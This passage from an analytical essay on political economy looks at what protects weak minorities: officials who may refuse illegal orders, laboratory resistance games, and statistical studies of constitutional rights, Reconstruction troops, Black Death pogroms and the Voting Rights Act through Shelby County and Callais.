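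### Officials who might not carry out the order

Rulers still need soldiers, tax collectors and clerks to carry out their orders. González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008) argue in *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity* that these administrators have restrained rulers more than citizens at large have. They define administrators as all those who carry out policy, including feudal lords and self-governing towns. An administrator who defies the ruler has an advantage over a protester, because his defiance weakens the apparatus that would otherwise punish him.

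Medieval Venice is one of the two main cases. Free men elected its ruler, the doge, for life, and at first no formal rules limited his power. Doges who wanted to become dictators usually tried to neutralise the great clans, which had the most capacity to govern and fight, and it was usually the clans that stopped them. The clans then built a system in which officials served short terms on overlapping councils and had to report each other's wrongdoing. From 1355 executioners carrying swords walked behind the doge in official processions, to show that he too was under the law.

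The same system left other Venetians weaker, because once the great families could cooperate, they imposed their will on everyone else and made membership of the Great Council hereditary. The families still needed ordinary Venetians for the army and navy, and González de Lara and colleagues suggest that this is why the families organised overseas trade to benefit the whole city.

Their account of England is similar, and it conflicts with Weingast's reading of 1688. Land prices and interest rates indicate that domestic property was already fairly safe before the Glorious Revolution. Some of the country's worst abuses of property rights came afterwards, because Parliament represented people with administrative power and could now act more effectively against those without it. In *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, they suggest treating constitutional rules as a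 result of rulers' dependence on administrators.

This is a historical argument rather than a formal model, and its main cases are the two Western states where constitutional government lasted longest. Wealth could also explain part of the pattern, since rich families and towns often handled administration. But the two histories make it hard to believe that limits on a ruler automatically protect people outside the group that imposes those limits.

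Simple arithmetic suggests why officials can be a better check than crowds. Suppose a challenge succeeds only if five groups of citizens all join, and each decides independently. Each group must join with a probability of about 94% to give $p=0.75$. Suppose instead that an illegal order needs five offices, also deciding independently, and fails if any one of them refuses. If that failure is as bad for the ruler as losing power, each office has to refuse with a probability of only about 24% to give the same $p$.

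In reality officials don't decide independently. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, modelled how each official's choice depends on what the others do. In their model, a ruler prefers an illegal policy but needs officials to put effort into it. Each official knows that the ruler may fall, and that a later government may then prosecute or dismiss people who carried out his illegal orders. The more effort an official makes, the worse her penalty would be. But if her colleagues work hard, the ruler is less likely to fall, so she is less likely to be punished.

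In their numerical example, an official works at level 2 on a legal order. On an illegal order she chooses her effort $e$ so that the benefit of a little more work equals the extra penalty she risks:

$$2-e = T(\bar e)\,(0.5+2e).$$

$T(\bar e)$ is the probability that an official will be penalized, and it falls as the average effort $\bar e$ rises. There are two stable solutions. If everyone's effort is about 1.88, the probability of a penalty is only about 3%, so working hard is sensible. If everyone's effort is about 0.59, the probability is about 84%, so making little effort is sensible. The two cases have the same officials and penalties, and differ only in what the officials expect of each other.

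The ruler accepts tighter legal limits when he expects officials to drag their feet. On a scale where his favourite policy is 3, he obeys any limit of at least 2.88 if he expects them to work hard, and any limit above about 1.59 if he expects foot-dragging. Well-known laws can help officials predict which orders their colleagues are likely to resist. Naqvi and colleagues add that an official is more willing to refuse if she expects lawful government to return, because a lawful government won't punish her for refusing.

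This mechanism offers more to a powerless victim than Weingast's does, because it can work without public protest. An official may decide not to beat a prisoner because she fears a trial in ten years, even if nobody cares about the prisoner now. But someone has to want that trial then. Dragu and Polborn mention foreign governments, human rights organisations and activists, who don't always have the influence to bring it about.

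Officials may also work harder on some illegal orders than on others. In one of Dragu and Polborn's examples, they work hard on mildly illegal orders and put little effort into worse ones, so the ruler chooses a mild violation. By the same logic, officials could work hard on illegal orders against an unpopular minority and resist similar orders against anyone else, even if the law did not distinguish between the victims.

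Rulers can also try to prevent resistance. Dragu and Polborn expect them to keep illegal policies secret, write vague emergency powers into the constitution, and appoint relatives or members of their own ethnic group, who would suffer anyway if the regime fell. Muammar Gaddafi, for example, kept Libya's regular army weak and his private army strong.

### Many equilibria, and rulers who need people

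These models have several equilibria, so they allow a ruler to obey the law in one country and break it in an otherwise identical one, which makes them hard to refute with any single case. They do explain why copying another country's constitution may achieve little, since adopting the same text doesn't ensure that people will have the same expectations of each other. Self-enforcing constitutions also seem to be unusual. A later paper that Weingast co-wrote cites findings that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years.

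The theory is easier to test when it predicts how behaviour would change with conditions. For example, rulers should be more cautious when violations are easier to see. But Dragu and Polborn warn that comparing countries can still be misleading. A country with harsher penalties for officials may have more violations than a lenient one if its officials expect each other to carry out illegal orders.

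Naqvi and colleagues get a single equilibrium by assuming that everyone is slightly uncertain about how much the government would gain from breaking the law. This is an advance, but much of the explanation now depends on how strongly people expect lawful government to return. The model also assumes that everyone can clearly see a violation, but in M's case it took two years to settle whether the judge's order was valid.

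The models also don't explain how a country moves from one equilibrium to another. Hadfield and Weingast say they don't yet know how to build legal order where it is missing. González de Lara and colleagues have no theory of when people with administrative power extend rights to others, and Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, still considers it unclear when powerful leaders accept limits that other self-interested people must enforce. Laboratory versions of Weingast's game can at least show which equilibrium people reach under known conditions.

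*Government Clubs and Constitutions* (2011) argues that a government's constitution is not self-enforcing. A private club has owners who profit when it keeps its rules, competes with other clubs, and has members who can go elsewhere. Governments lack these features, though federalism and democracy bring them somewhat closer to clubs. The claim is probably too sweeping, since some governments have long kept rules that disadvantaged them. But the point about members leaving is still important for weak minorities, who often have nowhere else to go.

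All these models also assume that the ruler needs other people, whether as taxpayers, trading partners or officials. Dragu and Polborn assume that a ruler cannot physically carry out all his decisions himself. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky find equality before the law more likely when coercion is limited and when people's extra effort is worth more. These conditions depend on the economy and technology, and could change while the constitution stayed the same.

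In the five-office example, each office refused with a probability of 24%, which was enough to deter the ruler. If he can do the same thing through just one office, $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.24. A violation is then worth about 6 to him, compared with 2 for obeying the law, even though every official is as willing to refuse as before.

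## Laboratory experiments on resisting a ruler

In Weingast's game, a pact against the ruler is stable, but so is an outcome where nobody helps the ruler's victims. Theory alone can't show which one people will reach, so the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui had students play the game for money. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), they analysed the choices of 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, including 144 from an earlier study.

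### Robbing one player and paying another

Each game had a leader and two responders. If the leader left both responders alone, he got 6 and they got 8 each. If he robbed both and succeeded, he got 12 and they got 2 each. He could also rob only one. The victim then lost 6 of her 8, of which 3 disappeared, 1 went to the spared responder, and 2 went to the leader, who ended up with 8. Each responder then chose whether to resist, at a cost of 1. If both resisted, the leader got nothing and they got 7 each. A spared responder who successfully helped the victim therefore got 7 instead of the 9 she would have had by doing nothing.

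Leaders soon learned not to rob both responders. In the first ten rounds, the responders jointly defeated 69% of these attempts, so a leader who tried it made about 3.7 on average, compared with a certain 6 for robbing no one. After that, 95.5% of robberies had a single victim, which was much safer for the leader. Among students who got new partners every round and couldn't communicate, both responders resisted these robberies only 7.1% of the time, so robbing one person earned the leader about 7.4 on average.

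Cason and Mui varied how long the same three people played together and whether the responders could send each other messages. These are their averages after the first 20 rounds:

| Who played together | Leader robbed someone, no messages | Leader robbed someone, messages | Both resisted a robbery of one, no messages | Both resisted a robbery of one, messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
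| Same partners for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same partners, with a 1 in 8 chance of ending after each round | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Same partners for all 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The games with an uncertain end are the closest to Weingast's model. With these payoffs, his pact is worth keeping for anyone who values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. The chance of another round was 7 in 8, so selfish players could easily have sustained the pact. Without messages, they mostly didn't. Leaders robbed someone in 87.9% of rounds, which was not significantly different from the rate among strangers. Results also varied widely between sessions with identical rules, as one would expect in a game with several equilibria. When partners stayed together for all 50 rounds and could send messages, leaders robbed someone in 10% of rounds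 in one session and 94.4% in another.

After a robbery, each responder privately told the other in a message whether she intended to resist, and neither had to keep her word. Across the four settings with messages, there were 2,312 robberies of a single person. In 1,107 of these, only the victim said she would resist, and the responders defeated the leader 25 times, or about 2%. When both said they would resist, they defeated him in 337 of 571 cases, or 59%. The victim's safety therefore depended mainly on the spared responder, who promised to help about a third of the time. Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith also found in 2010 that messages reduced robbery.

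Some of this help is hard to explain by self-interest. A student who got new partners every round lost money by helping and could not expect the victim to repay her. Cason and Mui think some people dislike the leader's gain enough to pay to prevent it. In the toy formula, $s$, the strength that others add to a weak person's side, can stay above zero when she has nothing to give in return. But the victim in this game had some power, since nobody could defeat the leader without her. No player in the game corresponds to the small group C, whose help makes no difference to anyone.

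### Helpers became the next victims

Leaders often retaliated against responders who helped a victim resist. Cason and Mui looked at the eight-round games in which the leader robbed someone in at least six rounds. In 13 of these games, he robbed one responder in the first round and both resisted, and in 10 of those he then robbed the helper. In 9 others, only the spared responder resisted, and in 8 of those he then robbed her. But across all the games in which the same players stayed together, leaders were more likely to stop robbing altogether after a spared responder had resisted. Weingast had analysed how repetition lets citizens reward each other for helping, but it also lets a ruler punish the first helper to deter others.

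To test how much this threat mattered, Cason and Mui changed the responders' labels at random each round of the eight-round game, so the leader could not tell who had helped before. Without messages, spared responders helped 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% when labels stayed fixed, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

Cason and Mui attribute the increase to safety from reprisals. But changing the labels also stopped the leader from robbing the same person every time. The responder he spared in one round was as likely as the other to be his next victim, which gave her more reason to want robbery to stop altogether. If this explains the increase, the result supports the earlier argument that weak people are safest under rules that strong people can't suspend for the weak alone. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

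In Cason and Mui (2007), *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, leaders who could read the responders' messages used them to choose whom to rob. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a ruler has good reason to monitor what his officials tell each other, and an official who quietly loses a file takes a smaller risk than one who openly refuses an order.

The percentages don't show how often people in a real country would resist. Students at Purdue typically earned $25 to $40 per session, so helping a victim cost roughly 10 to 20 cents. Real helpers can lose their jobs or their lives, which probably makes help rarer. But real citizens may share a religion or a party with the victim, while these students didn't know whom they were playing with. The differences between settings are better evidence because the stakes and the kind of student were similar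 throughout, though those differences could shrink if the ruler could jail people for sending messages.

The students also had no law to guide them. The instructions used neutral words, such as "earnings square" for what the leader chose, and nobody told the responders that he had done anything wrong. The low rates of help therefore apply to a setting where no public rule marked the robbery as a violation, and they do not show how much a court ruling or a constitution would have raised them.

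### Groups that protect their members

In Weingast's game, only the leader can rob anyone. Powell and Wilson's 2008 experiment on "Hobbesian jungles" instead let every player produce, attack and defend. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson adapted this design in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) to test an argument by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He thought that people without a government would form protective associations, groups that defend their members, and that the strongest association in an area would end up protecting everyone there. If he was right, weak people could get protection without a state, because the strong would use fewer resources protecting them than fighting them.

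Seventy-two students at George Mason University played in sets of six for 40 minutes. Each student started with 19 to 29 units, depending on their score in a quiz. A unit earned money while its owner left it in production, but the owner could also convert it into a weapon or a defence. An attacker with $o$ weapons succeeded against a target with $d$ defences with probability $o/(o+d)$, the same formula as the toy one for disputes. In half the sessions, players could also form groups, whose members automatically shared their defences and could lend each other weapons. An attacker with 5 weapons would beat a lone player with 5 defences half the time, but only a quarter of the time if that player belonged to a group of three with 5 defences each.

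Letting players form groups did not make these small societies more peaceful. On average, players kept 27.7% of their units in production when they could form groups and 35.1% when they couldn't, but with only six sessions of each kind, the difference was not statistically significant. The average player earned $14.50, while a player with an average number of units would have earned $44.35 if all players had left one another alone.

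Groups protected players who had accepted the founder's invitation to join. In one session a group grew from two members to five, and the sixth player never joined. In other sessions with groups, four players lost nearly everything, which Smith and colleagues counted as elimination. They do not report whether these players had started with the fewest units, so the experiment can't show that protection systematically went to the strong. But it shows that a protective group can become dominant and still leave somebody out.

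Nozick's prediction came true in one session, where a player in the stronger group proposed a truce and everyone eventually joined that group. In another session, all six players also joined a single group, but they kept robbing one another as often as before until it broke up. The group had no guardian to restrain its members, and its shared defences worked only against outsiders, so each member had to rely on her own defences against the other five.

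Some of the best outcomes came without any groups. In one session the players agreed in a chat room to stop stealing. The rule was self-enforcing because, as one player explained, "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them", and nobody attacked again. In another session, players gave back what they had stolen. In a third, much more violent session, one player gave units to two others who had been wiped out and had no obvious way to repay him. But such agreements were fragile. In a fourth session, one player prevented a truce that almost everyone else wanted by refusing to discuss it.

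Smith and colleagues suspect that groups encouraged players to think in terms of us and them. In every session without groups, a player suggested that everyone stop fighting and produce, but this happened in only half of the sessions with groups. Players also wrote "they" or "them" about ten times per session when they could form groups and about twice when they couldn't. The word count is weaker evidence than it seems, because any group gives its members outsiders to call "them".

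Talking did not reliably help either. Powell and Wilson's players couldn't communicate, and Smith and colleagues' players did no better on average with a chat room. But in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016), most players stole far less and most groups became much more productive when they could send free messages. Those players could also protect everyone's property together at low cost. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) gave players optional ways to protect themselves privately, and these tended to make outcomes worse. The designs differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that talk works better when people can use it to arrange protection for everybody than when each person or faction can arm separately. It may also be easier for two responders to agree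 to resist one visible robbery than for six armed people to disarm at the same time.

### Protectors who can rob the people they protect

A person who depends on armed protectors needs some way to stop them from exploiting her. Rogers, Smith and Wilson, in *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, studied one such way, leaving for another protector. They recruited 120 students and divided each set of twelve into four armed "elites" and eight "peasants". The elites won their position in a counting game, which the experimenters chose partly so that the winners would feel entitled to it.

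A peasant produced 10 cents every five seconds, but only while she lived in an elite's territory and he invested 2 cents in her. He could capture her and take her earnings by force, but this wasted much of what she produced. He could get at most 4 cents this way, leaving her with 0.9 cents. If he freed her, nothing was wasted, and she could decide how much to pay him or move to another territory. He could still expel her or threaten to capture her again. Elites could also fire on one another to drive away a rival's peasants.

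In half of the sessions, each of the four elites had room for three peasants, so there were twelve places for eight peasants. In the other half, each elite had room for only one, so four peasants were always left without protection or income. In the second half of play, free peasants kept 63% of what they produced when places were plentiful and 28% when places were scarce. The average peasant, including those who were captured or had no place, made about 5.5 cents every five seconds when places were plentiful and about 1.4 cents when they were scarce.

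In the chat records, when places were plentiful, one peasant asked a rival elite for better terms by telling him "im getting a solid 7 here". An elite in the same session told another peasant to pay more or he would capture her. Competition between elites therefore didn't remove the threat of force, and elites fought each other much more when they had room to take each other's peasants.

This experiment supports the relocation claim, at least where there is no law. The elites' power over any one peasant was the same in both versions, and so was her productivity. How much she kept depended on whether the armed elites needed her more than she needed them. Even peasants in the worse position had some leverage, because an elite with no peasants earned nothing. The experiment did not include protectors who could produce everything themselves.

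Elites also used less force when peasants depended on them more. In the second half of play, they held peasants captive 19% of the time when places were plentiful and 3% of the time when places were scarce. Rogers and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that elites with peasants waiting outside probably used less force because they could expel anyone who paid too little. Judged only by acts of force, peasants would seem better protected when places were scarce, even though they kept just 28% of what they produced in that version. Pettit's slave with the kindly master is in a similar position.

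## Statistical studies of courts, troops and minority safety

In the experiment with armed elites and peasants, the researchers decided how many peasants each elite had room for. Nobody can assign constitutions, courts or garrisons to real countries in that way, and a strong minority can often obtain both legal rights and safety. Its rights may then appear to protect it even if its safety comes entirely from its strength.

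A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 50 countries have a strong minority and another 50 have a weak one. Strong minorities are safe 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, with or without a constitutional right. Of the strong minorities, 40 have won that right, but only 10 of the weak ones have. Of the 50 minorities with the right, 39 are safe (36 strong and 3 weak). Of the 50 without it, 21 are safe (9 strong and 12 weak). The right seems to raise safety from 42% to 78%, although it has no effect.

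Statistical comparisons can also underestimate how much troops protect people. If a government sends troops where violence is worst, the places with troops will look dangerous even if the troops save many lives.

Researchers therefore prefer to follow places over time and test whether safety changed more where the law or the troops changed than elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything permanent about a place, but not the effect of something else that changed there at the same time.

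### Rights in constitutions

*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) tests whether adding any of six political rights to a constitution is enough by itself to make a country respect that right more. Chilton and Versteeg expected the effect to differ between rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to unionise and to form political parties, and rights that an individual can exercise alone, such as free speech.

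Their results fitted this expectation, and their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) extended the work to more rights. In *Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell*, they report that constitutional rights to unionise, form political parties and practise a religion are associated with better treatment in practice. They find no such association for rights to free speech, free movement, education and health care, or for bans on torture.

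Chilton and Versteeg start from the fact that a typical government has a near-monopoly on force, so a constitutional clause rarely changes its behaviour unless somebody imposes consequences for violations. A right to unionise lets unions exist openly, and a union then has members, money and a strong interest in defending the right, because the union might not survive without it. In a review of their book, the legal scholar Katerina Linos describes such organisations as built-in advocates. A prisoner being tortured by the police usually has no such organisation to defend him.

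One objection is that countries with powerful unions write union rights into their constitutions, and that those unions would have been safe anyway. Chilton and Versteeg tried to address this by adjusting for each country's general inclination to adopt constitutional rights, which, according to their abstract, reduces the bias from countries selecting their own rights. This helps, but that inclination differs from the strength of a country's unions or churches, so the objection still has some force against the very rights that appear to work.

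The objection that well-behaved governments are the ones that adopt bans has less force against the finding that torture bans show no benefit, since that bias should make the bans look more effective than they are. But countries with a recent history of torture may be especially likely to ban it, which would hide a real effect. An average effect of zero could also hide a few countries where the ban works well because judges and newspapers are free to act on it.

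These results are discouraging for people like M. The text seems to help groups that can already make trouble, which counts against emptiness, the view that a right adds nothing to the commander's interest. But the results are compatible with emptiness for people with no organisation, who are the people the substitution claim is about.

### Independent courts, in law and in practice

A ban on torture may fail because no judge is free to apply it. Judges are independent in law if, for example, they have secure tenure and the government cannot cut their pay. They are independent in practice if they rule against the government when the law requires it, and the government then complies. A ruler can leave every tenure rule in place while privately threatening judges or ignoring their rulings. Britain has no single written constitution, yet its judges held a minister in contempt in M's case.

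A constitution shows whether courts are independent in law, but their independence in practice is hard to measure. One method is to ask experts to rate each country's courts. But the experts know which governments torture people, and may rate the courts of milder governments more highly for that reason. Part of any link between independent courts and low repression would then come from how the experts made their ratings. Another method is to count how often governments obey rulings, but a government may obey every ruling because its courts never rule against it.

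Even with perfect measurement, the direction of causation would be unclear. A government that does not want to repress anyone has little reason to control its judges. Countries with independent courts would therefore tend to have less repression even if protection everywhere lasted only as long as the commander wanted it to. A comparison of countries at a single date cannot show whether independent courts restrain rulers or exist only because rulers tolerate them.

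Researchers can learn more when protection changes in some places but not in others under the same constitution. This happened several times in the history of Black Americans in the South.

### Troops in the American South

During Reconstruction, the years of federal intervention after the Civil War, Congress required the defeated Southern states to let Black men vote. From 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment to the Constitution forbade every state to deny the vote because of race. The amendment applied in every Southern county, but the army could cover only some of them.

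Slaves had some protection from everyone except their owners, because they were valuable property. Byun and Kwon (2025), in *Black Troops, White Rage, and Political Violence in the Postbellum American South*, cite a contemporary who observed that white men could not previously have shot slaves "without coming in conflict with the slaveowner". Emancipation ended that protection along with the owners' power, and former slaves badly needed a replacement. By late 1865 army commanders were deposing white judges and sheriffs and trying white offenders in military tribunals. One planter said of the attempt to restore near-slavery, "We ought to have waited till the troops were withdrawn".

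Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso, in *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, measured how the troops affected Black political power. They combined the locations of army garrisons between 1868 and 1878 with the home counties of Black politicians, more than a thousand of whom won seats in state legislatures or constitutional conventions in those years. They compared counties with and without troops over successive elections. Nearby troops made Black candidates more likely to win. The troops also increased the benefit of other advantages, such as a local office of the Freedmen's Bureau (the federal agency that assisted former slaves) or a large community of Black people who had been free before the war.

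The study's main weakness is that the army did not place its garrisons at random. Commanders may have preferred towns and railway junctions, where Black candidates might have done better anyway. But Jensen explains on the research blog Broadstreet that Congress shrank the whole occupation, so the number of posts in the South fell from roughly 200 in 1871 to 70 in 1876. Most posts therefore closed because of a decision in Washington, not local events. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the army still had to choose which posts to close first. Jensen's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

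Chacón and Jensen (2019), in *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation*, found that white supremacist groups committed fewer political murders in counties occupied by troops. Taxes were also higher in those counties, and fell more steeply than elsewhere after the troops left. The researchers conclude that the soldiers had stopped local elites from using force to regain what they had lost in elections.

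The studies strongly support dependence, the claim that protection needs someone with force who will use it. They also support discretion, since Congress could end most of the protection without changing the amendment. They are a poor test of emptiness. Most Black voters supported the Republicans, so Republicans in Congress had their own interest in letting Black men vote, and it is hard to say how much the amendment added to that interest. But for a few years an outside force protected people who could not have protected themselves, as the substitution claim says is possible.

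Temporary protection may also have increased violence after it ended. Byun and Kwon found that for decades after the occupation ended, white supremacists committed more violence against Black people in Southern counties where Black soldiers had served in the occupation than in other Southern counties. They attribute this to revenge by white residents who had found it humiliating to obey Black soldiers. They also cite Stewart and Kitchens, who found more of this later violence where Black residents had made greater gains during Reconstruction, especially in literacy.

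The army may have sent Black regiments to counties that were already more violent, which would weaken the case that revenge explains the violence. If Byun and Kwon are right, though, the toy formula $(a+s)/(a+s+b)$ is incomplete. When the helpers go home, $s$ falls to zero, and their stay may have raised $b$, the strength that opponents are willing to use. They think the army left too soon, not that it should have been gentler.

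### Jews and their rulers during the Black Death

During Reconstruction, protection depended on who had soldiers, but the garrison data cannot explain why the soldiers' commander changed his mind. A much older case shows more clearly what the protector stood to gain.

Medieval Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire paid a ruler to protect them. When the Black Death spread in the late 1340s, many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and mobs and town governments killed or expelled whole communities. In *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, Finley and Koyama (2018) found that communities under archbishops, bishops or self-governing imperial cities suffered more intense persecution than those under the emperor.

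Finley and Koyama suggest that the empire's divisions made rulers compete for the income they could extract from Jewish moneylending, and that this left Jews more exposed in a crisis. A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a ruler can collect 1 a year from a community, or let a mob destroy it and take property worth 8. Let $\delta$ be the probability, each year, that he will still be the one collecting next year. Protecting the community is then worth

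$$1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

At $\delta=0.9$ this comes to 10, so he protects the Jews. If $\delta$ falls to 0.8 because a rival may take over the revenue, it comes to 5, and he does better by taking the 8, even if he hates them no more than before.

However, who governed a town was not random. Cathedral cities and free cities may have had larger Jewish communities, stronger guilds or an older tradition of hostility than the emperor's own lands, and any of these could explain some of the difference.

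Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied the same massacres city by city and looked at what Jews could offer their neighbours. The plague made persecution more likely overall, but persecution was less likely in cities where a larger share of people died. They favour the explanation that a badly damaged economy needed the services of its Jewish minority more. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Koyama and Jedwab also report that persecution was rarer where Jews played an important economic role and more common in cities with a history of antisemitism.

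The worst-hit cities may have had too few healthy people left to organise a massacre. That would explain the link with deaths, but not why economically important communities were safer. Leverage seems to have mattered, as with the peasants in the experiment whom competing elites needed.

These findings are the best statistical support for the view that legal guarantees are empty, since the rulers' income and the cities' economic needs partly predict where Jews were safe. Yet neither study compares communities with the same economic value but different legal guarantees, so the guarantees may have helped too. Even under the emperor, Jews were safe roughly as a slave was safe from strangers, because their protector profited from them.

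### What the vote was worth after 1965

In the South, most Black citizens lost the vote again after Reconstruction through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests that officials applied unfairly. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy tests and let federal officials block new restrictions. Before the Act, fewer than 8% of eligible Black residents in Mississippi were registered to vote. By 1967 the share was above 50% in every Southern state, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the first version of a study of the Act's consequences.

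That study, *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012), tested whether the new voters benefited from having the vote. Only seven of the eleven Southern states had used literacy tests. Cascio and Washington tracked state aid to counties in all eleven over twenty years. Their method adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose, for illustration, that state aid in the literacy-test states grew by 30% in heavily Black counties and by 20% in mostly white ones, while in the other states it grew by 22% and 18%. Heavily Black counties gained 10 points on white ones in the literacy-test states and 4 points in the others. The 6-point difference would be the estimated effect of ending the tests.

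Cascio and Washington found that state aid shifted towards places with more Black residents. A 10% rise in turnout went with a rise of roughly 10% in state money. This is a large effect, considering that the Act did not specify how state governments should divide their budgets.

The same counties were also undergoing other changes, including school desegregation and new federal programmes. The third comparison accounts for changes that affected heavily Black counties across the South, but not for those concentrated in the literacy-test states. Money that reaches a county may also go to its white residents rather than its Black residents. Still, the finding gives some statistical support to Levinson's point that votes protect interests that nobody could list in advance, such as a share of the school budget.

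The Act also gave a powerless group some leverage. So few Black Mississippians could vote in 1964 that they could not protect their voting rights through elections, so someone else had to enforce the law for them. Once it was enforced, politicians who needed their support had a reason to treat them better without further orders from Washington.

### After federal review ended

Washington's main tool for protecting those votes was *preclearance*, which required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing any election rule. Komisarchik and White (2025), in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, report that the Justice Department reviewed more than 556,000 proposed changes between 1965 and 2013 and objected to about 2,300 from 1982 to 2005 alone. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval.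 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared this to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". Congress has not replaced the formula.

Her comparison shows why cause is hard to establish. Black and white Southerners were voting at similar rates by 2013, which could mean either that Black Southerners no longer needed the protection or that it was working. Removing it from some counties and not others created something close to an experiment for testing these explanations.

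There is good evidence that the protection worked when it began. The original formula singled out states with literacy tests, so the counties it covered were unusual from the start. Ang therefore studied the 1975 extension, which added 283 counties using cruder measures of turnout and minority population and left many states only partly covered. *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2022) cites his work among several studies that link the Act to higher turnout or better representation for minorities.

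Within 24 hours of *Shelby* ending the protection, Texas announced that it would enforce an identification law that federal officials had blocked. Komisarchik and White estimate that *Shelby* raised the probability that a formerly covered state would require photo identification by about 44 percentage points. This is what we would expect if politicians had discretion, since those who had already wanted stricter rules adopted them once nobody could stop them in advance.

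Researchers disagree about whether fewer Black citizens voted afterward. Morris and Miller (2025) find in *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew twice as fast in formerly covered counties as in similar counties elsewhere. Cirillo and Milyo (2026) find no harm to minority turnout or registration in *Does Federal Preclearance Make a Difference?*

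| Study | Data | Turnout after *Shelby* | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Komisarchik and White | Voter files by county, 2008–2020 | Black–white gap 0.7 points wider, not distinguishable from zero | Stops in 2020, during the pandemic |
| Billings and colleagues | Registered voters by census block, 2006–2018 | Black turnout down about 1 point relative to white | Uses a list from 2020, so it omits anyone whom officials had already removed |
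| Morris and Miller | Nearly a billion voter-file records, 2008–2022 | Gap grew twice as fast in formerly covered counties | Gives small counties as much weight as large ones |
| Cirillo and Milyo | National survey with checked voting records, 2008–2024 | No sign of harm | A national survey reaches few minority voters in any one state |

Komisarchik and White attribute most of their disagreement with Morris and Miller to how each team averages the counties. If nothing changed in one city with 100,000 eligible Black voters, but the gap widened by 5 points in nine rural counties with 1,000 each, it would widen by 4.5 points in the average county but only about 0.4 points for the average Black voter. Komisarchik and White weight by population because they care about the effect on voters and because guesses about voters' race are least reliable where few Black people live. Weighting by population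 is better for judging the total loss of votes, but it can hide serious harm in small places. Morris and Miller report that the effect was weaker in large urban counties such as Harris County, Texas, where local officials worked to keep voting easy.

Weighting may not fully explain the different results, because the studies also cover different years. The Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024) estimates that by 2022 the gap between white and Black turnout in formerly covered places was about 5 points wider than it would have been with preclearance, and that the effect had grown over time. Morris works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stronger voting rights, so the report does not independently confirm his paper with Miller. Komisarchik and White's data end before 2022, and their margin of error allows for a gap that widened by a little over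 2 points, enough to decide a close election. Cirillo and Milyo cover 2022 and 2024, and their result makes a continuing rise in the effect less likely, though a survey could miss an effect of a point or two.

Some early work suggested that turnout held up because the new restrictions angered minority voters, whom campaigners then mobilised. Komisarchik and White now find only weak signs of this, and Cirillo and Milyo find none. Komisarchik and White think it more likely that states and counties did fairly little that would keep people from voting.

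Even the most pessimistic estimate is tiny compared with what happened after Reconstruction. One plausible reason is that by 2013 Black Southerners had been voting in large numbers for nearly fifty years, and many politicians depended on them. If so, some of their protection came from their own votes rather than the federal government's discretion. But *Shelby* removed only one of their legal protections. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act still banned discriminatory voting rules nationwide, and a federal appeals court used it in 2016 to strike down a sweeping North Carolina law that it found had targeted Black voters. The case took three years, whereas preclearance could have stopped the law before anyone voted under it.

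The Supreme Court has since weakened Section 2 as well. On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, it struck down a congressional map that had given Louisiana a second majority-Black district. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reported that the 6–3 decision left Section 2 formally in place but stripped the Act of nearly all its force. According to Bloomberg Government's *Justices leave little of Voting Rights Act left after new ruling*, the majority set a stricter standard for challenging maps under Section 2. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the opinion that if progress has made present-day discrimination hard to find, "that is cause for celebration". Morris, writing for the Brennan Center, replied that the turnout gap had widened since *Shelby*, so the Court was again treating a protection's success as a reason to remove it.

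The midterm elections of November 2026 will be the first nationwide test since *Callais*, but turnout may be the wrong measure of the ruling's effect. The ruling concerns how states draw districts, and a state can let all Black citizens vote while spreading them across districts where they always lose. Komisarchik and White found no clear change up to 2020 in how often formerly covered counties had a Black member of Congress. If *Callais* reduces Black voters' influence, the first sign should be fewer of these counties with a Black member of Congress.

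## Case histories of weak minorities under legal protection

Case histories can sometimes show why a particular sheriff stood aside or a particular president sent soldiers. Statistical studies rarely can, though they can show whether protected groups were safer on average. Four questions help compare cases: who commanded the force, why they used it to protect a weak group, what leverage the group had, and what happened when the commander's interest changed.

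### Children who would not salute

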